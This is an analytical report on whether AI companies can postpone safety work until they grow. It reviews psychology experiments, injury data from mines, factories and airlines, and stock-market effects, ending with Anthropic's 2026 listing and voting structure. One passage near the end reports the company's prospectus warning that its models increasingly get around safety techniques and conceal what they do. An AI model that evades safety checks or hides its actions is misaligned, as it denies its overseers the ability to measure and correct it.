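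The result surprised the researchers, who had hoped the later option would raise savings. They included Benartzi and Milkman, and Milkman's earlier review had recommended this kind of commitment. The result also contradicted most of the experts surveyed, as 74 percent of 229 industry professionals and 62 percent of 85 marketing professors expected people to save more if they could choose between now and later.

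Reiff and colleagues explain the result by how urgent the employer's recommendation seems. They argue that employees who are offered "now" and "later" together infer that either will do, while those who are offered a later date only after declining to start now infer that the employer really wants them to start. In a second study, 2,682 employed people imagined that a new employer was offering them three benefit programs. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the urgency of the employer's recommendation at 4.55 when it offered both dates together, 4.88 when it offered only an immediate start, and 5.22 when it offered the later date as a fallback. The fallback also led to the most sign-ups, an average of 2.14 programs compared with 1.86 for an immediate start only.

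Urgency played a small role, however. Offering both dates together reduced immediate sign-ups from 1.86 programs to 1.49, and the lower sense of urgency accounted for only 0.009 of that 0.37 drop. Most of the rest may simply be because some people who would agree to start now prefer to start later when the form lets them.

Both explanations imply that a board or regulator that lets an AI company choose between acting now and acting later should expect less immediate action than if it had not offered the later option. It would do better to ask for the safeguard now and accept a binding later date only if the company refuses. The deferral claim applies once a later date has been set.

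### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Moral licensing means feeling freer to act badly after having acted well. In the original experiments by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who first had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely than others to express discriminatory attitudes in a hypothetical hiring task. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business, which is a corporate version of the same idea.

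Dozens of experiments followed, and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a clear average effect. But a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers publish mainly their successes. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) reanalyzed both with methods that correct for this. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled a wider set of 217 results, including studies whose authors had not predicted licensing. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared experiments in which other people observed the participants with experiments in which nobody did.

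| Evidence | Size of the licensing effect |
|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original result | 0.87 |
| Many Labs, a large replication project, repeating it | 0.15 |
| The two early meta-analyses | 0.31 and 0.32 |
| Kuper and Bott, correcting for publication bias | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| Ferguson and colleagues, studies that measured bad behavior such as cheating | 0.25 |
| Rotella and colleagues, participants observed, corrected for publication bias | 0.51 |
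| Rotella and colleagues, participants unobserved, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 |

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran the harshest test, reported in *Moral Licensing*. They drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times as large, which gave them 25 findings to compare. Of the original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing. In the repeats, two showed licensing, five showed the opposite (good behavior led to more good behavior) and 18 showed neither. The original samples had been so small that half of the studies had at most an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size found in the repeats.

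Rotella and colleagues' results may explain why the licensing effect so often disappears online, where participants are usually alone and anonymous. If licensing happens mainly in front of others, it has more to do with reputation than with conscience. People who have shown that they are decent can risk a lapse because others will excuse it. The analysis covers 115 experiments and 21,770 people, but other researchers will have to check how the team sorted experiments into observed and unobserved.

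Thompson's argument concerns what a company believes about itself, and there is almost no evidence for that kind of licensing. Reputational licensing is more plausible for an AI company, because it acts in front of governments, customers and its own staff. Outsiders may forgive a rushed release from a company known for caution when they would condemn it from a rival. This could happen without the company's leaders feeling any more virtuous, so looking for self-satisfaction among them would not test for it.

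Ferguson and colleagues also found a larger effect, of 0.44, in the other direction. People who had agreed to a small request to help were more likely to agree to a bigger one later. In one such study, people who agreed to help publicize a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. The cost of the first act may matter too. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which a costly good deed led to further good deeds and a free one led to licensing. They add that researchers don't understand well when each pattern occurs.

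For AI companies, this evidence favors making a modest but real sacrifice early over making none until a large one later. It applies to a company that neglects cheap precautions because it plans an ambitious one. But in the experiments someone asked for each favor, and a company that waits to act at a time of its own choosing may have nobody asking it to.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Critics of AI companies often fear that each compromise makes the next one easier. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, tested this idea on individuals in four multi-round experiments. People cheated more when the temptation to cheat grew step by step than when it appeared all at once. According to a summary by the Police Registration and Services Board, an Australian public body, the researchers think this happens because people justify small misdeeds more easily than large ones.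 Sociologists call a similar process in whole organizations the normalization of deviance.

In one laboratory experiment, participants did not cheat if they had thought about risks and possible bad outcomes just beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. An AI company could do something similar by reviewing the worst plausible outcomes right before each decision to release a model, instead of once a year.

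Other experiments contradict the idea that people slide gradually into corruption. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reports on four experiments in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had to work up to it. A single large offense may be easier to live with than a series of small ones, because each small one requires a new decision to do wrong.

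The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* also calls the evidence mixed, because some people make up for a lapse. In a second meta-analysis of 132 results and 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues found that people did compensate in this way, with an effect size of 0.27. They found no conditions in which bad behavior reliably led to more bad behavior.

That counts against a general slippery slope, although most of these studies looked at only two successive acts, and the effect may need more steps to appear. Welsh and colleagues' design is closer to a company's situation because the stakes rise over time, as they do for an AI company whose next model is worth more than its last. A company could also drop a commitment in a single decision, which anyone watching only for gradual erosion could miss.

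### Winning and power

Success could also change people who had done nothing wrong beforehand. In *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (2016), Amos Schurr and Ilana Ritov reported that students who had just won a contest of skill took more than their due in a later game of chance against someone new. They suggested that winners feel entitled. Andrew Colman and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the two studies they reported in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (2022), where they found no link between winning or losing and later cheating.

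Katherine DeCelles and colleagues argued in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that power makes people act more in line with who they already are. They measured moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of 173 working adults, people who felt more powerful acted more in their own interest at work if they had a weak moral identity, but not if they had a strong one.

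DeCelles and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each then decided how many points, from 0 to 10, to take from a pool shared with others. Points improved the chance of winning a prize. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

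Defenders of the deferral claim could cite this finding. If growth strengthens whatever values leaders already have, a company with conscientious founders should become more careful as it gains power, which is the bet on character that Habryka described. But 102 students is a small sample for testing an effect that depends on two factors at once, and writing about power for a few minutes is a poor substitute for having it.

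In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had participants act as leaders who decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. Some options increased the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom in how to divide the money. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

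The two papers disagree about whether good character protects leaders, and Bendahan and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their samples were larger and the power was real. Their setup also more closely resembles a growing company, where leaders gain both more people under them and more freedom of action. If the result carries over, the early conduct of an AI company's founders is weak evidence of how they will behave later. However, leaders in this game knew they were taking money from their followers. An executive who shortens a safety test may sincerely believe that everyone will benefit, which games about dividing money do not capture.

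### Fabricated data in behavioral ethics

Research on unethical behavior has had a serious fraud problem. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a famous paper reporting that people who signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form, before filling it in, were more honest than people who signed at the bottom. One of its experiments used mileage reports from thousands of car insurance customers.

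In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the original paper, and the journal retracted it. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence that someone had also tampered with the data in four papers by Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. One was the honesty-pledge paper, where the evidence concerned a different experiment. A Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies committing misconduct.

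Both were central figures in the field. *Behavioral Ethics* (Bazerman and Gino, 2012) surveyed the whole field months after the pledge paper appeared. Because of their influence, it is worth checking which results about postponement, success and power depend on their work.

In 2009, Gino and Bazerman published experiments on how people overlook other people's misconduct when it worsens gradually. Writers often cite these experiments alongside Welsh and colleagues. Gino did not co-write *The Slippery Slope*, but she, Welsh and Ordóñez wrote a magazine article about the research. Ariely co-wrote a 2002 study in which 73 percent of students chose to set early deadlines for their papers. Milkman and colleagues cite it as evidence that people value commitment devices. A preregistered replication of the work on deadlines later failed to reproduce its main result, and the replicators also found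 that the original data lacked patterns they would have expected.

Bazerman co-authored the retracted paper, as well as the theory of ethical self-prediction, the review by Milkman and colleagues, and *Future lock-in*. Nobody has shown that he altered any data, so these works are not suspect in the way Gino's are. But the four future lock-in experiments date from a time when psychologists commonly used small samples and did not register their plans in advance. Breman's field test is better evidence for the same point.

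Neither Gino nor Ariely was involved in Save More Tomorrow, the study by Reiff and colleagues, the daffodil sale, or the experiments on power by DeCelles and Bendahan. The meta-analyses of moral licensing are harder to classify, because they pool many authors' work and any bad data in that work would affect the averages. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting all their data again. Leif Nelson, one of the two professors who led the seminar behind that project, is also one of Data Colada's three authors.

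Fraud is probably a smaller problem than small samples. Most of the results that failed to replicate came from honest researchers who had too few participants, so readers can doubt a finding from 100 students without suspecting misconduct.

### From savers and students to executives and boards

The results that carry over best to AI companies are about how an arrangement works, because they depend least on who takes part. An automatic rule doesn't depend on anyone's resolve later, and someone who can choose between now and later will sometimes choose later. Both results should hold for a board of directors roughly as they do for a university employee.

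Save More Tomorrow relied on inertia. Employees could leave at any time, but few did, because leaving took some effort and the sums were small. A company's board, by contrast, meets regularly and has lawyers, and if a rule costs the company $1 billion a quarter, someone will propose changing it. An AI company would therefore need something stronger than inertia, such as an enforceable contract.

Savers also gave up spending money in return for a better retirement of their own. When an AI company gives up sales to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people outside it. Its leaders therefore have less reason to seek out a commitment device, or to regret not adopting one, so postponed safety commitments would probably work less well than postponed saving did.

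Results about character and feeling carry over less well to executives, who competed for their positions and have held power for years, whereas students in an experiment think about power for ten minutes. Experience might have taught executives to distrust their own predictions, or years of success might have made them trust those predictions more, and experiments on students can't show which.

Boards also decide as groups, and a group can correct its members' biases if someone in it is free to object. A director with no stake in this year's sales could act as the outside observer, whose forecasts about others were more accurate than people's forecasts about themselves. But if every director owns shares and expects the company to behave well, they will probably all make the same optimistic prediction.

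## Company data on money, demand and workplace safety

Company records are better evidence of how growth affects safety than experiments on students, and the most detailed records are of workplace injuries. Many American employers have to log every injury that needs more than first aid, so researchers can follow the same factory or mine through good years and bad ones. Injuries are also common enough for researchers to detect fairly small changes. The workplaces studied in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) had about four injuries a year for every hundred employees.

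Companies rarely record safety spending separately, although it might seem a more direct measure than injury counts. Golbe and Filer point out in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* that much of it is hidden in the cost of equipment and training or in a slower assembly line. For example, when the aluminum producer Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles an hour on one production floor, most of the expense came from slower work. Injury counts reflect all these efforts, but they also depend on luck and how hard people are working.

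### Slack and the opportunity cost of safety

Growth can affect safety in two opposite ways. It can give a company slack, meaning money and staff beyond what it needs to survive, which makes precautions easier to afford. But if the company grows because demand is high, the opportunity cost of safety also rises, because the company gives up more output or sales when it puts effort into safety.

Suppose a mine can make work safer by buying roof supports for $50,000 or by stopping for a day of training. It digs 100 tons of ore a day and makes a profit of $100 on each ton, so the training costs $10,000 in lost profit. If a rise in the price of ore doubles the profit per ton, the mine can pay for the supports more easily, but the day of training costs $20,000.

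Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, put both forces into a model. A company chooses its output, q, and its safety equipment, E, to maximize

pq − κA − RE

Here p is the price of the company's product, A is the number of accidents, κ (kappa) is the cost of each accident to the company, and R is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. Accidents rise with output and fall with equipment and training. Training takes workers away from production, so a company that raises its output trains them less.

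A higher price leads the company to produce more, which causes accidents both directly and by crowding out training. The higher price also improves the company's finances, which lowers R, so the company buys more equipment and has fewer accidents. Theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. Money from another source lowers R without making output more valuable, so accidents should fall. This prediction assumes that equipment and output affect accidents independently. If better equipment makes fast work less dangerous, a company with extra cash may also speed up.

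### Debt and windfalls

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether a company's finances affect its injury rate. They matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that ran them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work, the figure was 6.5 percent. Debt in later years did not predict injuries in earlier ones, so the accidents probably hadn't caused the debt.

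Bad managers could still cause both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
- Oil prices swung widely during the 2000s, which changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

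Injuries fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8.7, 11.9 and 8.4 percent, with one estimate from each of the three events. The tax holiday and oil prices had stronger effects at companies with more debt.

Each test has weaknesses. Companies with debts due during the crisis differed from the others in several ways, and their injury rates were already on a different trend. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so separate errors are unlikely to have produced the same pattern all three times.

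Golbe and Filer's results agree with Cohn and Wardlaw's on profits but not on debt. In 5,492 safety inspections from 1972 to 1987, Golbe and Filer found fewer serious violations at companies with higher profit margins, but generally also at companies with more debt. One possible reason is that the threat of bankruptcy makes managers more careful. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a company short of money may cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence is stronger on this point because they counted injuries and had a much larger sample.

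These findings support the version of the deferral claim in which growth pays for safety, but they give less support to the version in which a company grows on borrowed money. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's computing deals could have enormous revenue and still have little money to spare.

### What mining booms do to safety

The tax holiday gave companies cash without making their products more valuable. AI companies mostly grow because customers want more of what they sell, so mining is a better comparison. World markets set the price of most metals, and American mines are too small to influence it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, Russia sold so much aluminum that the price fell everywhere. The price a mine gets for its metal can therefore change sharply for reasons unrelated to how the mine is run.

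Charles and colleagues collected prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 and compared them with the injury, employment and inspection records of American mines. To separate the effect of money from the effect of demand, they looked at companies that mined more than one metal. Suppose a company has a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises and the price of gold doesn't, the company has more cash and can pass some of it to the gold mine, where the output lost to an hour of training is worth the same as before.

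| After a 1 percent rise in | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The price of the mine's own metal | Hours worked | +0.33% |
| | Injuries per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| | Violations found in routine inspections | +0.13% |
| | Violations involving high negligence by the employer | +0.05% |
| The prices of other metals mined by the same company | Injuries | −0.02% |

Booms made mines more dangerous, but extra cash alone made them slightly safer. The effects look small because they are for a 1 percent price change. If the relationship held for larger changes, doubling the price would raise injuries per worker by about 11 percent.

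Charles and colleagues checked the cash result in two ways. They counted only sister mines in other counties, because a company is less likely to move workers between counties, and the result held. They also replaced the sister mines' prices with the price of a random metal that the company did not mine, and the result disappeared.

The two injury figures show that when a boom raises both cash and opportunity cost, the effect of opportunity cost outweighs the effect of cash. They don't measure by how much, because only part of the profit from silver reaches the gold mine.

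Some of the extra injuries in a boom happened to new employees, but injuries also rose among people who had worked at the mine for more than six months. Falls and machinery accidents increased, as did injuries from overexertion. Charles and colleagues take this as a sign of poor maintenance and training as well as longer hours.

The figure for injuries per worker is weaker because the number of injuries rose by only 0.14 percent while hours rose by 0.33 percent, which would normally mean fewer injuries per hour. Both results are possible because a mine with no injuries has a rate of zero however many hours its staff work, so its extra hours do not lower the average rate. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how researchers handle these mines. The evidence that booms hurt more miners is stronger than the evidence that they made each hour of work more dangerous. The rise in negligent violations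 gives some support to the second claim because it points to managers' choices, although inspectors also have more to find at a busier mine.

Richer companies did no better in a boom. A 1 percent price rise increased injuries by about 0.07 percent at companies with a single mine and by 0.16 percent at companies with several. Charles and colleagues had predicted a larger increase at companies with several mines because these companies can already move money to where it is needed. Extra cash therefore removes no obstacle to safety, while the higher price still makes safety more expensive. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.058), but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the deferral claim were true.

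The mines also showed no sign of using the money from a boom to become safer afterward. If they had spent it on lasting improvements, high prices should have led to fewer injuries a year or two later, but prices five and nine quarters earlier had almost no effect on injuries. This is the closest the mining data come to a direct test of postponed safety. The result is discouraging but not conclusive, because some improvements may take longer than two years, and a mine may have nothing left to spend once prices fall.

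Charles and colleagues cite a study by the economist David Hummels and others, which also found more injuries and sickness among workers when export demand rose lastingly. This is evidence against a possible objection that metal booms are short, so mines rush to sell while prices are high, whereas a company that expects lasting growth has time to invest.

### Whether neglect helps companies survive

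*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) tracked more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. Organizations whose workers had filed injury claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those with no claims, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected safer organizations to last longer, since a company that neglects safety might eventually lose staff, customers or money.

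The organizations with the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe. Those with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, unless the claims cost more than about $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claim costs were more likely to put young, small or fast-growing organizations out of business, so these organizations had the strongest reason to protect their workers, though they probably had the least money to do it.

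This is awkward for the deferral claim, because it suggests that companies escape a penalty for carelessness once they are established. It does not show that established companies are more careless. Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, writes that the companies best equipped to provide safe workplaces are "the least likely to do so", but the claim in the study's abstract is only that they benefit most from not doing so.

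The result also depends on how well claims measure safety. Pagell and colleagues used disabling claims, which involve at least three days off work or a likely permanent disability. They chose severe injuries because workers and employers are less likely to hide them. But many injured workers never file a claim, sometimes because they fear losing their jobs. A large company with a proper personnel department may record injuries that a struggling company would hide, and the large company may survive longer for reasons unrelated to safety.

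Having no claims is also weak evidence that a small organization is safe, because a shop with five employees could go ten years without a serious accident by luck. An organization that lasts 25 years has more time to have an accident than one that closes after two, so a fair comparison has to account for age.

The mining study suggests another explanation, that high demand both keeps a company in business and causes injuries. Injuries and survival could then go together even if neglecting safety did not help companies survive. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth, output per worker, staff turnover, industry and calendar time, but some of their measures were indirect. Fisher College of Business notes that the data could not show why organizations with claims lasted longer.

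Cohn and Wardlaw's data, by contrast, suggest that neglecting safety hurts companies financially. When a company's injury rate rose by one standard deviation, its value the next year was 6.1 percent lower. Bad management could also explain this, but the result fits what some safety professionals call the business case for safety. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* (2017) quotes one of them, a former California safety official, who says employers get back two to three times what they spend on safety. This finding and the Oregon study's could both be true, since injuries might reduce a company's value without threatening its survival. The Oregon study is therefore good evidence that the market doesn't reliably eliminate unsafe employers, but weaker evidence that they survive because they are unsafe.

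### Financial targets and airline accidents

A company can also neglect safety because it is about to miss a target, even if it is not short of money. Investors punish companies that earn less than analysts forecast, sometimes severely. eBay's share price fell by 22 percent when the company missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

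In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts had injury rates about 12 percent higher than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, this means about one worker in 24 was hurt each year instead of one in 27.

In companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries rose both when discretionary spending, which includes training, fell and when workloads increased. That fits the idea that managers cut safety spending and ask people to work faster to reach the target. Ozel told EHS Today that managers "might decide to risk injuries" for the sake of investors. On the blog, Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers may simply overlook safety, because an approaching target is more vivid than a remote chance of injury.

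The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each case, someone outside management makes injuries more expensive. Analysts may have some of the same effect. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and more discussion of safety when those companies presented their results. This finding does not establish how a stock market listing affects safety overall.

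Studies of airlines disagree about whether profits affect safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents when profits were lower, particularly at the smaller carriers. According to Golbe and Filer, an earlier study by Golbe found little relationship between profits and safety. They also describe a study by Talley and Bossert in which profits affected maintenance spending, but that spending had no significant effect on accidents.

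Peter Madsen, who studies risk-taking in organizations, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). He found that accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well above or well below them. This could explain some of the disagreement, because extra profit would bring one airline up to its target and take another well past it. The finding also resembles what Caskey and Ozel found. The measure of accidents is crude, because BYU News notes that the 915 accidents in the data range from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane.

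This suggests that how close an AI company is to a target may matter as much as how much money it has. A company with ample cash could still cut a safety test short to meet a launch date or a revenue forecast. Growth helps only if the company's targets rise more slowly than the company grows.

### Cash and opportunity cost in an AI boom

A boom gives a growing company more cash but also raises the opportunity cost of safety. Defenders of the deferral claim usually mention the cash. When demand for an AI model doubles, its developer can hire more safety researchers, but each week of delay also costs twice as much in lost sales. The conflict is especially direct for computing power, because a company that is short of chips must choose between using them to test a new model and using them to serve paying customers.

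The mining model therefore gives a reason why a rich company might spend money on safety more easily than time. The company's safety budget could grow every year while it spends less time testing each AI model.

Money from outside the boom would be more promising. An AI laboratory with a large grant, or with a parent company that earns its money elsewhere, is somewhat like the gold mine when silver prices rise. Google, for instance, can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. The comparison is loose, because Google also sells AI and could lose customers if it delays. Investors' money is less helpful than a grant because investors usually provide it to make the company grow faster.

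The best time for a company to work on safety would be after a boom, when it still has its cash but no longer turns away customers. If that is what "established" means, the deferral claim is more plausible than the mining results suggest. But a frontier AI company may not reach that point for a long time, because demand may keep growing. A delay also costs an AI company more than it costs a mine. A gold mine can stop for a week and still sell its gold at the world price, but an AI company that stops may lose its customers to a rival's newer model.

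These effects are modest, and most companies in the studies did not abandon safety when they were busy or short of cash. But they operated under safety laws, and most had to insure their workers. Violations rose during booms even at American mines, where the law requires two to four routine inspections a year. AI companies face much less outside enforcement, so a boom could affect their safety decisions more.

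### Injuries to workers and harm to outsiders

Workplace injuries mostly hurt people whom the company pays and needs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury costs a company about $99,000. They attribute a good part of this to the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and the rest to factors such as lost production and higher insurance premiums. These costs make up κ in Charles and colleagues' model and give even a selfish company a reason to prevent accidents.

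When the victims are outsiders, κ may be much smaller. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud cannot ask the developer for higher wages, and may never learn which model the criminals used. Unless courts or regulators make the developer pay, it has less reason to prevent that harm than a mining company has to prevent injuries to its workers. Growth could then do more damage than we would expect from the injury data, because the opportunity cost of safety would rise with little to offset it.

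Airline passengers are in between, because they don't work for the airline but can choose another one after a crash. AI companies' customers can also leave, but they may not do so over a risk that falls mainly on other people.

Tail risk, the risk of a rare and very severe event, also differs from the risk of workplace injuries in how hard it is to tell whether precautions work. Managers of a factory with four injuries per hundred workers can see within a year or two whether a new precaution is working. An AI company could skip precautions against a catastrophe for years without anything going wrong, and its leaders might conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company is worth, and bankruptcy would spare its owners from paying the rest.

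AI companies have some advantages over the companies in these studies. Their leaders and staff would be among the victims of the worst disasters, and many say they joined to help prevent them, which is rarely why people go into mining. Injury data can't show how much such motives matter when demand is high, because hardly any of the companies studied were founded to make their industry safer.

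## Stock market listing, investors and control

Growing companies usually take on outside owners, and many eventually sell shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic did so in November 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably until 2027, according to Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026).

In theory, a listing could make a company safer or more dangerous. Listed companies have to disclose more, face more pressure from the public and politicians, and can raise money more easily when they run short. But private owners often have much of their wealth in one company, so big gambles appeal to them less, and some live among the people who work for them.

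### Coal mines under public ownership

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied American coal mines that were bought by a listed company or whose owner went public. Safety violations then rose sharply, mostly those linked to unlikely accidents, which increased by nearly 57 percent. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that listed owners took the risks most likely to cause accidents.

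Deaths at the mines also rose fourfold relative to the sample average, although deaths are so rare that a few accidents can change that figure a lot. Miners dug 13.2 percent more coal per hour, which Gilje and Wittry value at $3.19 million a year for the average mine. Violations rose mainly at the mines where productivity rose most, so the extra output probably came partly from taking fewer precautions.

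A manager may trade safety for profit even when the owners lose by it. Suppose a shortcut at a mine adds $3.19 million to yearly profit but creates a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs $200 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year, so the owners would be better off without the shortcut. But a manager who stays for five years has a 90 percent chance of leaving before any disaster, and shareholders who never visit the mine see only the higher profit.

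The whole effect appeared in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that managers are under the most pressure to raise output in those years, because shareholders can't easily tell whether low profits come from the market or from bad management. Charles and colleagues, however, found that injuries in metal mines rose when prices went up. Both results could be right, because high prices make each hour of work more valuable, while low prices make managers of listed companies anxious to look competent. AI companies have mostly faced the first kind of pressure, but a listed one could face the second if its growth slows.

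Safety got worse mainly where the previous private owner had strong local ties, which suggests that some of those owners had been looking after their neighbors. Violations and coal output also rose at listed companies' mines that ended up much farther from an inspector after the federal mine inspectorate closed or moved some of its offices. Privately owned mines did not change in this way. However, only a few offices moved.

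### Fewer injuries at listed companies

By contrast, Liang and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* that injuries were less common at listed companies than at comparable private ones. They attribute the difference to outside scrutiny. The media pay more attention to safety at listed companies, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators also made more non-routine inspections of listed companies and imposed larger penalties for the violations they found.

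Safer companies may also be more likely to list, which would produce the same difference. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020), a study of companies that left the stock market when private equity firms bought them, provides some evidence of this. Companies whose injury rates fell more after the buyout were more likely to return to the market. The newspaper closures are better evidence for Liang and colleagues' explanation, because they changed the scrutiny of a company without changing whether it was listed.

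Cohn and colleagues found that injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent of their earlier average between the four years before a private equity buyout and the four years after it. They matched 244 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from 13,452 of their workplaces, and compared these with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also cited the companies less often after the buyouts, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. Injuries fell even though buyouts usually load a company with debt, which tends to raise injury rates.

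The improvement was larger at companies whose accounts had shown signs of inflated profits, and at those with many analysts or with shareholders who traded often. This fits the idea that buyouts free managers from short-term targets, though Cohn and colleagues call this conclusion speculative. Executives they interviewed instead attributed the improvement to the new owners collecting more information, sometimes including safety data, and monitoring it throughout the organization.

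### What outsiders can see

The coal study and the study of listed companies measured different things, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Employers log injuries, so a reporter or regulator can notice when there are too many. A poorly maintained safeguard against an explosion is much harder to notice, and the explosion may never happen. A listed company could therefore reduce the harms that outsiders count while saving money on precautions they can't see.

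In both studies, safety also worsened more at listed companies than at private ones when scrutiny weakened, whether because newspapers closed or because inspectors moved away. This suggests that safety at listed companies depends more on being watched.

The buyout study fits this explanation less well, because ordinary injuries fell at companies that had just left public view. The likely reason is that private owners differ. A family that has run a mine for decades may care about the town, while a private equity firm owns the whole company, demands data and hopes to sell at a profit. Private equity firms may also have chosen companies with unusual room for improvement. A stock market listing probably matters less than whether someone with power over the company looks closely at safety.

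The most serious AI risks resemble the hazards that got worse in the coal mines, because they are rare and hard to see, possibly even for the developer. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing. As a result, the company's ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Rising premiums, which push ordinary employers to prevent injuries, may therefore do little to prevent the worst outcomes.

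Risk disclosures are a point in favor of listing. Anthropic spent about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page prospectus on risks to its business, and investors can hold a company to account for misleading statements in such a document. But outsiders can't use a general warning to check whether the company skipped a particular test.

### Anthropic's shares and votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26. Trading began on November 19, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed. The sale raised about $91.6 billion for the company before fees, at $83 a share. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

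These investors got very little control. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
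| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how much new stock the company issues, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the Class A result. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

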